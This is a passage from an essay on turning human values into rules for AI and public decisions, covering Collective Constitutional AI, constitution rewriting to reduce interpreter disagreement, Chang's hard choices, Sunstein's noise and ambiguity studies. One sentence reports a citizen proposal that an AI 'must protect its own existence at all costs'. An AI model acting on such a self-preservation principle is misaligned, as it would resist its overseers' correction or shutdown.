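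Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and considered the combined algorithm fair. In a test on the charity's past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. These results are encouraging, but a test on past donations can't show how staff and volunteers would respond to the recommendations. Lee and colleagues also found that how they helped people build the models may have influenced the beliefs people expressed, and therefore the models themselves.

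It is harder to get usable instructions from a larger public. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes. According to He and colleagues, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A third was that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The developers had to filter the proposals and rewrite those with enough support as instructions for choosing between responses, so the people who voted for a statement had not voted for its final wording.

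### Narrowing the range of answers

He and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a rule could make their panel of twelve legal interpreters, all simulated by one language model, agree on it. A smaller model suggested new wordings for the five rules that most divided the panel. In one version of the method, the smaller model wrote ten wordings at a time, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement on a set of difficult conversations. In another, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text.

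They then measured the average entropy of the original rules and the best revisions on 5,000 new conversations:

| Subject of the rule | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| **Torture, slavery and cruelty** | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| **Privacy, family and property** | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| **Freedom of thought and expression** | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| **Threats to humanity** | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| **Long-term risks to humanity** | 0.337 | 0.016 |

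When one of twelve interpreters disagrees with the rest, the entropy is 0.41. The original rule on threats to humanity therefore produced about as much disagreement as one dissenter in every conversation, and the revised rule about as much as one dissenter in 8% of conversations.

The first rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revision only forbids promoting or condoning it. (One passage in the paper has the two versions the wrong way round.) Most of the test conversations probably had nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it satisfied the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the revision. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a duty with a weaker prohibition.

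Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the chosen ones. Their assessment is also a judgement, and someone who wanted the AI to speak out against cruelty might disagree. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee what the rulemaker intended. For example, a housing office could make its officers agree perfectly by replacing "unfit for children" with "has no front door", but it would then house the wrong families.

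The other approach leaves the rule alone and tells everyone to interpret it the same way. Courts have guidelines for this, called canons of construction, and broader theories, such as keeping to the text or following its purpose. He et al. gave their panel of five models the twelve legal strategies one at a time. For all five rules tested, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no guidance. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about acting solely for humanity's benefit.

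Allowing fewer interpretations can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't. If ten of twelve interpretations lead to "complies" and two to "doesn't comply", the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only two of each raises it to 1. A single interpretation that everyone follows correctly would bring entropy down to 0, but someone has to choose it. That choice decides the case if a narrow reading of "unfit" excludes the damp room and a broad one includes it.

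### Choices with no best answer

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices need a person even when all the facts are available. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out her argument using an apple pie and a lemon sorbet. Alice has tasted both, and only taste matters:

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the pie alone.
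3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally good, the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet, which contradicts line 3.
5. The pie is therefore not better than, worse than or equal to the sorbet.

Alice can still compare them, so Chang says they are on a par, and calls a choice between such options a hard choice. The family in the damp room and the man in his car may also be on a par. Suppose an officer can't say that either is worse off, and someone then gives the man a warm blanket. If the two cases had been equal, the family would now clearly need the flat more. But most officers probably still couldn't say who needed it more.

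A sceptic could answer that the officer doesn't know enough to notice a small difference. Chang rules this out for desserts because Alice is the authority on how they taste to her. Chang's reply is weaker for housing, because the officer has no first-hand experience of sleeping in that car.

Goodman concludes that AI can't and shouldn't resolve hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which gives each result a single number. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, so they can't represent parity, where neither option is better and the two aren't equal. Parity also makes it harder to infer values from behaviour, since Alice might pick the pie without thinking it at least as good as the sorbet.

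However, programs don't have to reduce everything to one number. Suppose a program gives each dessert two scores and calls one dessert better only if neither of its scores is lower and at least one is higher. The pie gets 6 and 8, the sorbet gets 7 and 7, and cream raises the pie to 6.2 and 8.2. These scores satisfy all three of Chang's premises about the desserts. Chang might say that the program represents options that can't be compared, which she distinguishes from parity, but it could still detect such cases and stop to ask someone.

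In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang recommends something similar. She doubts that any government could stop machines from making decisions for people, and wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person. She thinks tossing a coin is acceptable when people are uncertain, when the options can't be compared, or when a concept is vague. In a hard choice, however, the options themselves don't justify a coin toss, though an outside reason, such as saving time, might. According to Goodman, Chang believes that people can create a reason to choose an option by committing themselves to it.

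This account is attractive when someone is choosing between careers in law and graphic design, because she will live the life she commits to. But a housing officer's commitment would affect other people, so the council seems a better body to make it, for instance by announcing that it will put children first. Goodman's argument is compatible with this, since in it people commit to an idea of fairness that they can then build into an AI system. So even if hard choices need a human commitment, officers needn't make a new one for every file.

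### Inconsistent judges

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a practical reason to limit officers' discretion, based on work with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony. In a talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements. When Kahneman asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums, they differed far more than the company's executives had predicted. Sunstein describes four kinds of noise, which could all affect housing officers:

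- occasion noise, where an officer rates the same file differently on different days;
- level noise, where one officer is generally more generous than another;
- pattern noise, where one officer gives more weight to children and another to sleeping outdoors;
- scaling noise, where two officers agree that a home is quite bad, but one writes 6 and the other writes 8.

If one officer rates everyone on the list, level and scaling noise shouldn't affect who comes first. Pattern noise still can, and Sunstein says it is usually the largest kind. He also warns that errors don't cancel out. If one officer rates a family too high and another rates a different family too low, the average rating may be right, but both decisions could be wrong.

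Sunstein cites bail research that found that replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 42% without increasing crime. He attributes these potential gains to noise in judges' decisions and to their tendency to give too much weight to the current charge. But he accepts that an algorithm can be perfectly consistent and still be bad. For example, a law that gave everyone convicted of a certain crime five years in prison would have no noise but could still be bad.

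Chang, who replied to the talk, argued that nobody can identify noise without first deciding which differences between cases matter. In her example, a parent refuses to let a teenager stay out late during the pandemic, then allows it three weeks later, when infections have fallen and he has been stuck in his room. The circumstances justify both answers, even though the answers look inconsistent. She also thinks a good judge considers things besides the risks of crime and flight, such as whether a defendant who informed on his gang would be safe on the streets.

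Her point about bail seems right, because the algorithms in the research improved only the outcomes they were designed to improve. Her objection to measuring noise is weaker when several people judge the same file, because no differences between cases can then justify different answers. The officers might all have defensible values, but an applicant can't choose which officer's values will apply. If the office assigns files at random, it is in effect tossing a coin between putting children first and putting rough sleepers first. Someone who agrees with Chang that a coin shouldn't settle a hard choice therefore has a reason to want the office to decide its priorities beforehand.

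### When ambiguity is useful

Lawmakers sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose. If a park bans "vehicles", its managers can apply the ban to electric scooters as soon as they appear, whereas they would have to amend a list of banned machines. Vague wording may also help opponents agree on a law, because each can expect it to mean what they want. However, people may not know what a vague law requires of them, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague.

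Dong and colleagues tested whether vague proposals attract broader support. They used four public discussions on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. One was about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan, and the others were about climate policy in Austria. Pol.is divides the participants into groups that vote alike, usually two. If p_A and p_B are the shares of two groups that agree with a statement, its bridging score is

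min(p_A, p_B).

A statement supported by 80% of one group and 30% of the other therefore scores 0.3. If ambiguity helps people compromise, more ambiguous statements should score higher. The researchers found no significant relationship between ambiguity and score in any of the four discussions.

They also examined an experiment in which small groups in Britain discussed political questions and an AI system wrote statements meant to express their common ground. In groups that started out divided, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seemed to make supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

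This is some evidence against using vague language to win public support, but it doesn't test the usual argument about lawmakers, which is that two parties negotiating a bill may accept a vague clause, even if neither likes it, because they would rather pass the bill than settle the clause. Participants on Pol.is weren't negotiating and had nothing to lose by rejecting a statement. The study was observational, so differences in length or tone might have hidden an effect. The ambiguity scores also came from simulated raters, whose ratings had matched real people's only moderately on university speech policies.

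The study didn't test whether vague rules adapt better to change, either. That would require following vague and precise rules for years to see which needed amending and which led to unfair decisions. He and his colleagues argue that the value of vagueness depends on the institutions that guard against misinterpretation. If a family reports a danger the office has never seen, such as a neighbour storing hundreds of old scooter batteries, "unfit for children" can cover it immediately, unlike a humidity limit. But unless the surveyor records her decision where other officers can find it, the next family with the same neighbour may get a different answer.
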